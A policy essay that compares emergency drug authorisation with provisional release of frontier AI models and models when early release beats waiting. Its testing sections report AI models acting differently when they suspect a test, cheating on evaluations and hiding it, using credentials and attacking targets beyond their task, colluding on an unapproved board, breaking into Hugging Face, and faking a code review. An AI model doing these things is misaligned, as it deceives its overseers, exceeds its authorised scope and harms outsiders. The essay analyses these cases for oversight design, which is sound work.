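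The policy relied on each manufacturer to check its own product, much as the EU's internal control does for most listed AI systems. Self-checking gave honest and dishonest companies the same faster route to market, and buyers could not easily tell them apart.

### COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are the strongest case for early authorisation. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries by December 2021, or 19.8 million including deaths missing from official counts. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) estimated only about 2.5 million over a longer period, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. The estimates differ so much because each team had to assume how many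 people would have caught the virus without vaccines and how many of them would have died.

Neither figure measures the benefit of authorising early, since the vaccines would eventually have gained approval anyway. The FDA approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 23 August 2021, a little over eight months after its EUA, and until then every dose in the United States was given under emergency authorisation. *Deaths and Hospitalizations Averted by Rapid U.S. Vaccination Rollout* (Schneider, Shah and colleagues, 2021) estimated that vaccination had prevented about 279,000 American deaths by the end of June 2021. This estimate also comes from a model, but it covers only doses given under emergency authorisation. Even if it is several times too high, the benefit was far greater than any harm that monitoring has found.

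The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which FDA authorised on 27 February 2021, had a rare side effect that combined blood clots, often in the brain, with a low platelet count. One of the roughly 22,000 people who received the vaccine in its main trial developed the disorder. The company paused the trial to investigate, but a single case could not establish the cause. On 13 April, 45 days after authorisation, federal agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine because six women had developed the disorder among nearly seven million people vaccinated.

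Use resumed ten days later with a warning. By March 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases, or about three per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. At that rate a trial of this size would usually have had no cases. In May 2022 FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one, and in June 2023 it revoked the EUA at the manufacturer's request. Monitoring caught the problem quickly partly because the disorder was so unusual, whereas six extra heart attacks among seven million people would have gone unnoticed.

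### Accelerated approval

Accelerated approval relies on a quick, indirect measure of a drug's benefit until a later trial confirms it. Most of these approvals have been for cancer drugs. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer drug approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, often because the drug had improved another indirect measure, such as the time before a tumour grew. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 remained unresolved.

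Confirmatory trials are also often late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS inspector general examined the 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date.

Approving drugs on uncertain evidence will let in some that don't work, and the harm depends on how long they stay on the market. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for twelve years. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which 36% of those on the drug and 55% of those on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. In the confirmatory trial of 1,708 women, published in 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the drug group were no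 healthier.

FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer demanded a hearing, which took place two years later. The agency withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the trial's result. By contrast, it had ended the hydroxychloroquine authorisation within days of the RECOVERY trial's result. A company with an approval, unlike one with an EUA, could contest the withdrawal and keep selling the product in the meantime. Congress created a faster withdrawal procedure at the end of 2022.

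### Whether early access keeps people out of trials

A patient who can get a drug from any doctor has less reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo. *The evidence base for emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 treatments* (Knowlson, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) warns that EUAs may discourage participation in this way. The case of Makena supports this. The drug was already in common use in the United States while its confirmatory trial was recruiting, and only 23% of the women who took part were American. The manufacturer then argued that the trial had failed because foreign participants were at lower risk. Early approval had weakened the trial and given the company an argument for disregarding it.

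The evidence from hydroxychloroquine is mixed on whether an emergency use authorisation (EUA) makes it harder to recruit for trials. Novartis gave up on a trial planned for 440 hospital patients because it could not recruit enough people, according to FDAnews' *NIH and Novartis End Late-Stage Hydroxychloroquine Trials*. A government trial that sought 2,000 people outside hospital enrolled only 20, but the EUA never covered such patients, and one recruiting centre blamed bad publicity about the drug, as GeekWire reports. Another government trial, which ran over almost the same months as the EUA, enrolled more than 470 of about 500 planned hospital patients, according to HealthDay. It stopped because the drug was very unlikely to help.

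Paneth and colleagues reply to Knowlson's group that researchers published 18 randomised trials of plasma after its EUA and only two before, so the EUA may have encouraged research. This comparison proves little, because trials take months and many of those 18 must have begun before the EUA or in countries where it did not apply. The number of trials also matters less than their size. Ten trials that Abani and colleagues pooled with RECOVERY had 1,495 patients in total, about an eighth as many as RECOVERY's plasma comparison. Together, the ten trials suggested a 23% lower death rate, which could have been chance, and the difference almost disappeared once RECOVERY's patients were added.

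Hospitals leave most patients out of trials even when patients can't get the treatment through an emergency authorisation instead. During the first wave, doctors at five English centres randomised 430 of the 2,082 patients admitted with COVID-19, or about 21%, according to *How achievable are COVID-19 clinical trial recruitment targets?*. That share was enough for RECOVERY because hospitals across the country recruited for the same trial.

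Early authorisation disrupted the vaccine trials at a later stage. Most volunteers in the Pfizer-BioNTech placebo group took the real vaccine within months of the EUA. By then the trial had shown about 91% efficacy over six months, enough for approval, but it could no longer measure how protection faded over the years. The objection that early authorisation undermines trials is therefore strongest when a product becomes widely available before its main trial has finished recruiting. A regulator can avoid much of the damage by waiting until recruitment is complete, or by limiting supply to the trial wherever one is open. The FDA included a weaker version of the second condition in its hydroxychloroquine authorisation, leaving hospitals to judge whether a trial was feasible.

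### AI tools in the pandemic

Researchers also rushed to build AI systems to diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed these systems in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020) and kept updating the review. In an early 2021 update, they covered 232 models, some of them simple statistical scores, and judged two promising enough to test further. In the final update, they assessed 606 developments or tests of prognostic models and rated 29 (5%) at low risk of bias. Most of the others had used too few patients or had not measured performance properly.

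Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, screened 2,212 papers, examined the 62 that met basic quality standards, and found that none described a model fit for clinical use. Several teams had unknowingly used X-rays of small children as their examples of patients without COVID-19. A model trained on such images can score well by telling children from adults, but it will then fail when all the patients are adults.

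Both reviews covered published research, and hospitals never used most of these models. Many hospitals did use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 built into the record software of the American company Epic. It estimates how likely a patient is to need intensive care or die. Epic developed it before the pandemic, using data from patients with other illnesses. In April 2020 the health news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were applying it to COVID-19 patients, while many were still struggling to check whether it worked for those patients.

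In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) tested the index on 392 patients at the University of Michigan, about a quarter of whom deteriorated. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who deteriorated and one who did not, the index gave the first a higher score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was fairly good at identifying small groups at very high or very low risk, but less useful for everyone in between. Hospitals that had adopted the index early were moderately lucky, since they could not have known beforehand how well it would perform. A result from one hospital also did not guarantee the same elsewhere.

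FDA reviewed a few AI devices under emergency use authorisations (EUAs). In June 2020 it authorised CLEWICU, software that predicts respiratory failure and unstable circulation in intensive care, and cleared it through an ordinary route early the next year. In March 2021 it authorised an armband from the company Tiger Tech that used machine learning to screen people without symptoms for COVID-19. In a hospital study of 467 people, of whom 69 (15%) were infected, the armband flagged 98.6% of the infected and correctly identified 94.5% of the rest as uninfected. With the same accuracy in a school where one person in 200 was infected, only about one in twelve of those flagged would have the virus. FDA therefore allowed the armband only as a screening aid after a temperature check, not as a replacement for a diagnostic test.

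Researchers could produce better evidence even in the first wave. The 4C Mortality Score, one of the two models that Wynants and colleagues singled out, predicts the risk of death in hospital from eight routine facts such as age and oxygen level. British researchers built it on 35,463 patients admitted up to 20 May 2020 and tested it on 22,361 admitted in the following weeks. Like RECOVERY, the study drew on hospitals across the country that had agreed to collect the same data.

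### What separated the good cases from the bad

The clearest difference between these products was whether a randomised trial was finished or well under way when they were authorised. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Johnson & Johnson vaccines already had trial results. Hydroxychloroquine had none, but a large British trial was under way and showed within weeks that authorising the drug had been a mistake. The FDA relied on the same trial to assess plasma, after an American programme that could have included a control group went ahead without one. A country that releases a product early can use trial evidence from abroad only if another country holds the product back for trials.

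A trial is also quicker when the outcome is easy to measure. Death within 28 days and infection with symptoms are both unambiguous, and both happened soon enough for trials to count them. Researchers testing Makena had to wait for pregnancies to end and then check the babies' health, and the trial took about nine years. Makers of antibody tests often lacked a reliable set of people whose past infection status was known, which they needed to check their results. AI tools usually predicted measurable outcomes, such as whether a patient went to intensive care, but most developers lacked enough suitable patients on whom to test those predictions.

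Someone must also be able to act on bad results. The FDA could revoke an EUA in a day, and after the RECOVERY trial reported its plasma result, doctors cut back largely on their own. Paneth and colleagues report that the share of American hospital patients receiving plasma fell from about 40% to 10% by March 2021, although the EUA remained in force. The AI Now Institute describes doctors, insurers and whistleblowers as a second line of defence in medicine that catches some of what regulators miss, and finds little equivalent for AI. No regulator had authorised the Epic index for COVID-19, so there was no authorisation to revoke. Each hospital had to find out for itself whether the index worked and decide whether to switch it off.

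## What evidence about an AI system can exist before and after release

FDA has already applied the tests for an emergency use authorisation (EUA) to AI systems with a single medical use, such as the armband that screened people for COVID-19. One hospital study was enough to estimate how often the armband gave a wrong result.

A frontier model could pass the "may be effective" test if the request named a use. For example, hospitals can count the software flaws they repair with a model's help, and would know within a few weeks whether it was useful. Weighing benefit against risk is much harder, because most of the potential harm comes from other uses, other users and behaviour that nobody asked for. Even evidence of benefit, which is easier to gather, is often missing. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* summarises a discussion among specialists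 in medicine, law and computing. One of its conclusions is that policymakers have concentrated on harm and lack clear evidence of the specific benefits that AI systems offer.

### How well drug regulation fits frontier models

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether frontier models could go through "approval regulation", in which a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they cannot sell the product otherwise, and the regulator can make a sensible decision only because the tests follow those rules.

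The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Customers can change a frontier model's behaviour by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or by connecting it to software that lets it use tools. It is then unclear whether the result is a new product, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about the others. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Carpenter (2024), pointed out that a regulator can define the product too broadly or too narrowly. A broad definition would cover so many models that inspectors would have little time for each, while a narrow one would let dangerous models escape review.

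The harm is also hard to estimate. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong, and they have decades of data on liver damage, for example. Carpenter illustrates the problem for AI with a simple model from insurance. The total harm by time *t* is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. For a drug, trials give an estimate of how often liver damage occurs, and medical experience gives an estimate of how bad it is. For a frontier model, nobody has good figures for either, and some of the events may be of a kind that nobody has thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst harm in the past is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell's example is the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

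Finally, harm from a frontier model can spread to people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mostly injures the patients who take it. A drug that fails its trials is not released, but thieves may copy a model that fails its tests, or another laboratory may build a similar one. One country's rules would therefore give limited protection if developers could move to a country with weaker rules, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines.

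They still consider it too early to rule out approval regulation, though they do not claim it is necessary. Drug regulation also acquired its present powers and methods over time. In 1906 Congress let the government remove bad drugs from the market, but it did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. European drug regulators also grew stricter and closer to the American ones, although competition for business could have made them more lenient. Some of the conditions needed to regulate frontier models through approval may already be developing. Training one takes so much money and computing power that few companies can do it, and a regulator could detect large training runs.

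Learning by experience can harm people, however. The American law that first required evidence of safety before sale followed a disaster in 1937, when a company sold a new liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI could leave a society in a condition that is hard to escape, and gradual learning would then come too late.

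Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a possible approval process for AI models, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and again before deploying it. During training, the regulator and developer would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. Such requirements can be very specific. Aircraft rules, for example, require that a flight attendant have an emergency way into the cockpit in case the pilots become incapacitated.

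Salvador rates several problems with this plan as "deep", including writing a complete list of requirements for a frontier model and proving that a model meets them. Both matter for emergency release. When the FDA authorises a vaccine early, it knows which evidence is missing, such as the last four months of safety follow-up. Without a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, regulators could not say precisely how far an early release falls short.

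The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes another approval gate for critical uses, after the one for the model itself. The AI Now Institute prefers FDA-style review at this later gate, and suggests that regulators of the underlying models look to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. Both ideas could apply to an emergency request from hospitals, with the health regulator judging whether the tool helps hospitals and a different body judging how the model might affect everyone else.

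### The case against approval before release

Opponents of drug-style approval for AI begin with the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett raised the idea of such approval, gives the heart drug propranolol as an example. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this class of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It also points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas an AI model is often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months.

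That comparison exaggerates the delay, because the years counted for a drug include its discovery. But the three months of missing tests in the hospital example would still take up between a fifth and a third of such a model's useful life. People who go without the model during those months don't recover the lost benefit when the tests turn out well.

Another objection is that "proven safe" has no agreed meaning, and whoever defines it can make the proof take as long as they like. Salvador's difficulty in writing the list of requirements supports this. An emergency test avoids part of the problem because it requires only that benefits outweigh risks, but someone must still estimate the risks. The essay also warns that large companies can bear legal costs and delays that would ruin a start-up or a university laboratory. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers,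 at least until training methods that need less computing power made it a poor guide to danger.

The legal objection is based on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which makes it very hard for the government to ban speech in advance. AI models produce text and other information, so an approval requirement might count as such a ban. The AI Now Institute's experts had a similar worry and suggested that requiring approval for sales might be legally safer than requiring it for marketing. The objection is probably weaker against conditions on a paid hacking tool than against a ban on publishing a model's weights, which looks more like a ban on publishing a text.

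These arguments oppose compulsory approval for every advanced model. The same essay supports voluntary testing and says it is reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful tools. Its position could therefore be compatible with much of what a provisional release to hospitals involves, as long as the government did not require everyone else to wait for certification.

### What tests before release show and miss

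A test can give much stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended network once has the ability to do so, but if it fails a hundred times, it may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions.

In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about how a system will behave in use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. They describe a robot controller that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulation had idealised how the gripper bends. More simulated tests of the same kind would not have helped. With frontier models, the weak link is often the assumption that a model behaves in use as it does under test.

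A language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, whereas a drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI models, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study in which they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The training reduced the share of tests in which it took such an action from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, so the 0.4% figure is not a straightforward forecast of behaviour after release.

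Scoring creates a different problem. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model took advantage of flaws in the test setup, dug out answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. It cheated more often than any other publicly tested model. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

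| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. If a regulator had required extra safeguards for models above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended entirely on the scoring rule. The FDA reduced this kind of problem with COVID-19 vaccines by publishing its thresholds before the results came in, and an AI regulator could likewise fix the scoring rule in advance. It would still need a better test, because no scoring rule can show what the model could have done without cheating. The cheating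 is also useful evidence, because a model that evades the rules of a test may evade other rules too.

Tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, gave results that seem to conflict. OpenAI ran it in a simulation of the company's own coding tasks and concluded that it kept to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the simulation produced 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case Astra took a service's password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to get round a safeguard.

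The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested Astra and Sol in a fully simulated hacking exercise. With OpenAI's misuse filters switched off, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for these supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will later install.

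Astra had fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol in office coding, but attacked out-of-scope targets more than four times as often in AISI's hacking exercise. Both results can be right because the tasks were different. AISI's exercise is the closer match for a hospital that wants a model to probe its own network. However, its 29.2% figure is not a forecast for the hospital, which would probably have the filters switched on. A model that recognised the simulation might also have attacked more freely because nothing real was at stake.

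### Harm during testing

Collecting evidence about an AI system can be dangerous. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and that they had been taking part in a test of hacking ability.

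METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Approval before release would not have prevented this attack, because it happened during a test. No one could have relied on a quick shutdown either, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely source.

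AISI had a related problem in its hacking tests. It gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The programmer Simon Willison notes that most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one incident he describes, an agent submitted a change with hidden malicious instructions to a real software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

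The agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Cutting them off would have made the tests safer, but also less like the conditions in which criminals would use the models. Drug trials also expose people to danger to learn something, but participants consent and a regulator must permit the trial first, whereas the maintainers of that software project had not consented. This is a reason to extend oversight to the tests themselves. A developer that asked for emergency release could show how it had contained its agents during testing, and Salvador's plan would go further by requiring approved security measures before training begins.

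### What a limited release teaches

Real use avoids some of these problems. The tasks are genuine, and the model has less reason to treat them as a test. Suppose the developer gives its flaw-finding model to 40 hospital security teams, who complete 200,000 tasks without a serious incident. By the rule of thumb for drug trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of incidents is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent tasks:

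3 ÷ 200,000 = 0.000015, or 1.5 incidents per 100,000 tasks

That bound is less reassuring once the developer releases the model to everyone. At 100 million tasks a day, a rate of 1.5 per 100,000 would mean 1,500 incidents a day. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the trial cannot show this. To bring the bound down to one incident a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tasks, or three full days of unrestricted use.

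No small trial can therefore rule out a large number of incidents after full release, but widening access in steps can limit the number at each stage. If the developer went from 200,000 tasks without an incident to 2 million, the same bound would allow about 30 incidents in the second stage, and the developer could stop if they began to appear. In general, after a stage with no incidents, the bound for the next stage is three times the factor by which use grows, so a tenfold increase gives a bound of 30 at any scale.

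The calculation puts a limit on the number of incidents, N(t) in Carpenter's formula, but not on their severity, Y. Thirty cases of a model reading the wrong file might be tolerable, but one attack that shuts down a hospital's intensive care unit would not be.

It also assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble later ones. Adversaries break this assumption because they do not choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in a million gets past the model's safeguards. There is about an 18% chance that such a request will appear in 200,000 ordinary tasks. An attacker whose software tries 5 million variations has a better than 99% chance of finding one, and can then reuse and share it. Carpenter cites a 2023 program that automated this kind of search and often needed fewer than twenty attempts to get round the safeguards of the models of that time. Developers now run their own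 automated attacks before release, as OpenAI did with Astra, and check that past tricks no longer work. They learn more about deliberate misuse from such attacks than from any number of clean tasks from honest hospitals.

A change of users matters even if none of them is malicious. Security specialists would notice if the model suggested a dangerous repair, but a small clinic without such staff might carry it out. Tasks from one team tend to resemble each other. If incidents depend mostly on how a team has set up its network, the trial contains 40 independent cases rather than 200,000, and the upper bound on the share of teams that would have an incident is about 7%. The developer would then learn more by adding hospitals than by adding tasks at the same ones.

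The bound holds only if the teams notice every incident. If they would recognise only one in ten, it rises tenfold, to 15 per 100,000 tasks. The delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack suggests that missed incidents are a concern even for a leading developer watching its own agents. When an incident is found, someone must still work out whether it was chance or a sign of a wider risk, as with the single clotting case in the Johnson & Johnson trial.

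A limited release is better suited to measuring benefit. If 80 hospitals want the model and only 40 can have it at first, the developer can choose the 40 at random. The other 40 then form a comparison group that shows how many flaws hospitals repair without the model. The American convalescent plasma programme lacked such a group. Choosing at random would add almost no burden for the developer, because it has to refuse half of the hospitals anyway.

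### Hosted models and open weights

All of this depends on how people get the model. A developer that hosts a model can count tasks, block some of them, replace a faulty version and end access. After an open-weight release, it loses that control and no longer knows how many tasks people have run (*n*), so it cannot calculate a bound.

Open weights also change which test results matter. AISI switched off OpenAI's misuse filters to measure what the models would do without them. Customers of a hosted model would usually encounter those filters, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. They can also retrain the model to make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, which research cited in *Certified Safe* found easy with models available in 2023. Tests without safeguards are therefore the relevant ones for an open-weight release. They also matter for a hosted model if its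 weights might be stolen, because a thief could remove the safeguards in the same ways.

Salvador therefore proposes different requirements for each kind of release, including open weights, hosted access and internal use. A model's good record as a hosted service can show that it is useful, and perhaps that it makes few accidental errors, but not what will happen once its weights are open and outsiders have removed the filters.

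The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring websites that host models to take dangerous ones down and to alert regulators when they cannot. This would slow the spread of new copies but would not recall existing ones, so publishing a frontier model's weights can never be a provisional release.

Open weights can still be the right choice in some cases. A hospital could run an open model on its own computers without sending a company details of the hospital's weaknesses, and independent researchers could examine the model without asking for permission. These are reasons to publish a model once testers understand its risks well, but they are poor reasons to publish it earlier, because a hosted release can provide much of the benefit while the missing tests continue. The next section estimates the value of being able to withdraw a model.

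### Conditions for a provisional release

Limiting who can use the model is the simplest way to limit misuse. Banks must check customers' identities to deter money laundering, and Salvador describes proposals for similar checks on companies that rent large amounts of computing power. For the hospital model, the developer would need to know which institution was requesting access, who would operate the model and which networks they were entitled to probe. A vetted hospital can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, so access should cover only those networks.

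Misuse filters can catch some of what vetting misses, but they also block legitimate work. A security team has to find and test flaws, which a filter against hacking should prevent. Developers can partly solve this by treating users differently. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If the hospital teams get looser filters than the public, the release depends more on vetting those teams properly.

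Logs should record who used the model, which version they used and what it did. The version matters because a company could obtain permission for one model and deploy another, which Salvador calls "model substitution". An outside body should be able to inspect the logs, since a developer that profits from the release has a reason to overlook evidence of problems. The logs would also list unrepaired flaws in hospital networks, which makes them a target for criminals, so whoever holds them needs better security than the hospitals have.

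Incident reports should include near misses, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends. A hospital that stops the model just before it disables a patient monitor has learned something the other 39 need to know. Reports must also come from outside the group of users, because an attack might hit a company that has never heard of the release. The institute proposes an easy way for people to complain, and an AI ombudsman to record known harms. It also proposes a legal duty on developers to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful, without which the regulator could only ask them to do so.

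An expiry date deals with tests that a company has promised to finish later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to carry out further studies. Carpenter's earlier draft cites another review, of drugs approved from 2013 to 2016, which found that more than seven in ten such commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020. The companies could keep selling their drugs in the meantime.

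If the hospitals' access ends after three months unless the developer delivers its missing safety tests, the developer loses those customers if a test is late. The regulator could also stop the model without proving that it was harmful. Hospitals in the middle of a repair might need a few more days of access, much as the FDA lets patients finish a treatment after it revokes an authorisation. The regulator should set the length of that extension before anyone depends on the model.

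## When releasing early does more good than waiting

The effects of the developer's model, which finds software flaws in hospital systems, can be counted in days of hospital closure. The numbers here are invented. The model has a 90% chance of being good and preventing 10 days of closure a month, and a 10% chance of being bad, meaning that it helps criminals more than hospitals and adds a net 60 days of closure a month. A 3-month test will show whether the model is good or bad, and a newer model will replace it after 24 months.

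If the developer waits for the test, it releases only a good model, and hospitals benefit for the remaining 21 months. The expected number of days prevented is

0.9 × 10 × 21 = 189

If the developer releases the model now and withdraws it as soon as the test shows that it is bad, a good model helps for all 24 months and a bad one does harm for 3:

(0.9 × 10 × 24) − (0.1 × 60 × 3) = 216 − 18 = 198

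Early release is better by 9 days. But if nobody can withdraw the model, a bad one does harm for the full 24 months:

216 − (0.1 × 60 × 24) = 216 − 144 = 72

Waiting is then better by 117 days, although the model, the test and the threat to hospitals are the same as before.

### How well withdrawal has to work

In practice, withdrawal stops only some of the harm, since criminals keep the flaws they have already found. Let *s* be the share of a bad model's later harm that continues after withdrawal. Write *p* for the probability that the model is good, *b* for its monthly benefit if good, *h* for its monthly harm if bad, *T* for the length of the test and *H* for the whole period. The gain from releasing early instead of waiting is

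G = T × [pb − (1 − p)h] − s × (1 − p)h × (H − T)

The first part is the expected net benefit of using the model while the test runs, and the second is the harm that remains after the model is withdrawn. With the numbers above, G = 9 − 126s, so early release does more good than waiting only if s is below 9/126, or about 7%.

An AI system with one narrow use may meet that condition. When a hospital switches off a score that predicts which patients will deteriorate, the bad predictions stop, so s is close to zero. For a model with open weights, s is close to 1. For a hosted hacking tool, s is in between and depends mostly on how quickly hospitals patch the flaws that criminals found while they had access.

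An emergency usually strengthens the case for early release by raising b. If attacks on hospitals doubled and a good model prevented 20 days of closure a month, G would be 36 − 126s, and early release would do more good than waiting as long as less than 29% of the later harm continued after withdrawal. A worse epidemic strengthens the case for releasing a vaccine early in the same way, because it raises the vaccine's benefit without worsening its side effects. But a wave of cyberattacks also means more criminals who could misuse the model. If b and h both doubled, the break-even would be back at 7%.

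### Limiting who gets the model

Suppose the developer gives the model only to vetted hospital teams until the test is finished, and that this keeps half of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. The gain is then

G = 3 × (4.5 − 0.6) − s × 0.6 × 21 = 11.7 − 12.6s

Even with perfect withdrawal, the limited release is better than releasing the model to everyone, because the limit removes 16.2 days of expected harm and only 13.5 days of expected benefit. The break-even point rises to about 93%. If withdrawal fails completely, the limited release is 0.9 days worse than waiting, while the full release is 117 days worse.

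A limit has this effect only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. Halving the number of users at random would halve both, and the break-even would stay at 7%. Most of the protection comes from vetting users and restricting which networks they can probe, rather than from having few users.

### Changing the inputs

The table gives the highest probability of a bad model at which early release still beats waiting, with the other numbers as before.

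| | Withdrawal stops all later harm | Withdrawal stops none |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 14% | 2% |
| Limited release | 45% | 9% |

Waiting is worth less if the test is unreliable. Suppose the test catches only 80% of bad models. A bad model that passes then does harm for the last 21 months whether or not the developer waited, so each choice loses about 25 days and the gap between them under perfect withdrawal is still 9 days. The break-even for s rises slightly, to 9%. If the test is poor enough, there is no reason to wait for it. For example, if it caught half of the bad models and wrongly failed 40% of the good ones, a model that failed would still have only a 12% chance of being bad. Releasing a model does more harm than good on average only if that chance is above 14%, so the developer would release it whatever the result.

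A developer can strengthen its case for early release by testing slowly. If testing took 6 months instead of 3, G would be 18 − 108s, and early release would do more good than waiting as long as less than about 17% of the later harm survived. A regulator that receives an emergency request should therefore ask why the tests are unfinished and whether more staff or computing power would finish them sooner.

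Hospitals could measure b within weeks, and the developer has a fair idea of T. For a frontier model, nobody can estimate p, h or s well. There is no long record of earlier models from which to estimate p, h depends on what criminals decide to do, and s can be observed only after a withdrawal. The developer, which profits from the release, will often supply these numbers.

A regulator can still use the formula to find out which guesses affect the decision. For the limited release, almost any value of s gives the same decision, so it would be more useful to check whether vetting really removes nine-tenths of the harm than to refine the estimate of s.

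### The option value of waiting

Environmental economists studied the same choice in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land now or keep it for another period. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards developing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. Development is irreversible, its future benefits are uncertain, and the uncertainty disappears at the start of the second period. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their average will undervalue waiting, because someone who waits can develop the land only if the news is good. The option value is the amount by which the analyst undervalues waiting.

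In the hospital example, a developer that ignored the coming test result would value waiting at 63 days, which is 21 months at an average of 3 days a month. It would release now, because an irrevocable release is worth 72 days. A developer that planned to act on the result would value waiting at 189 days. The option value is the difference, 189 − 63 = 126 days, which is the number that multiplies s in the formula. A partly reversible release destroys the share s of this value, while an irrevocable one destroys all of it.

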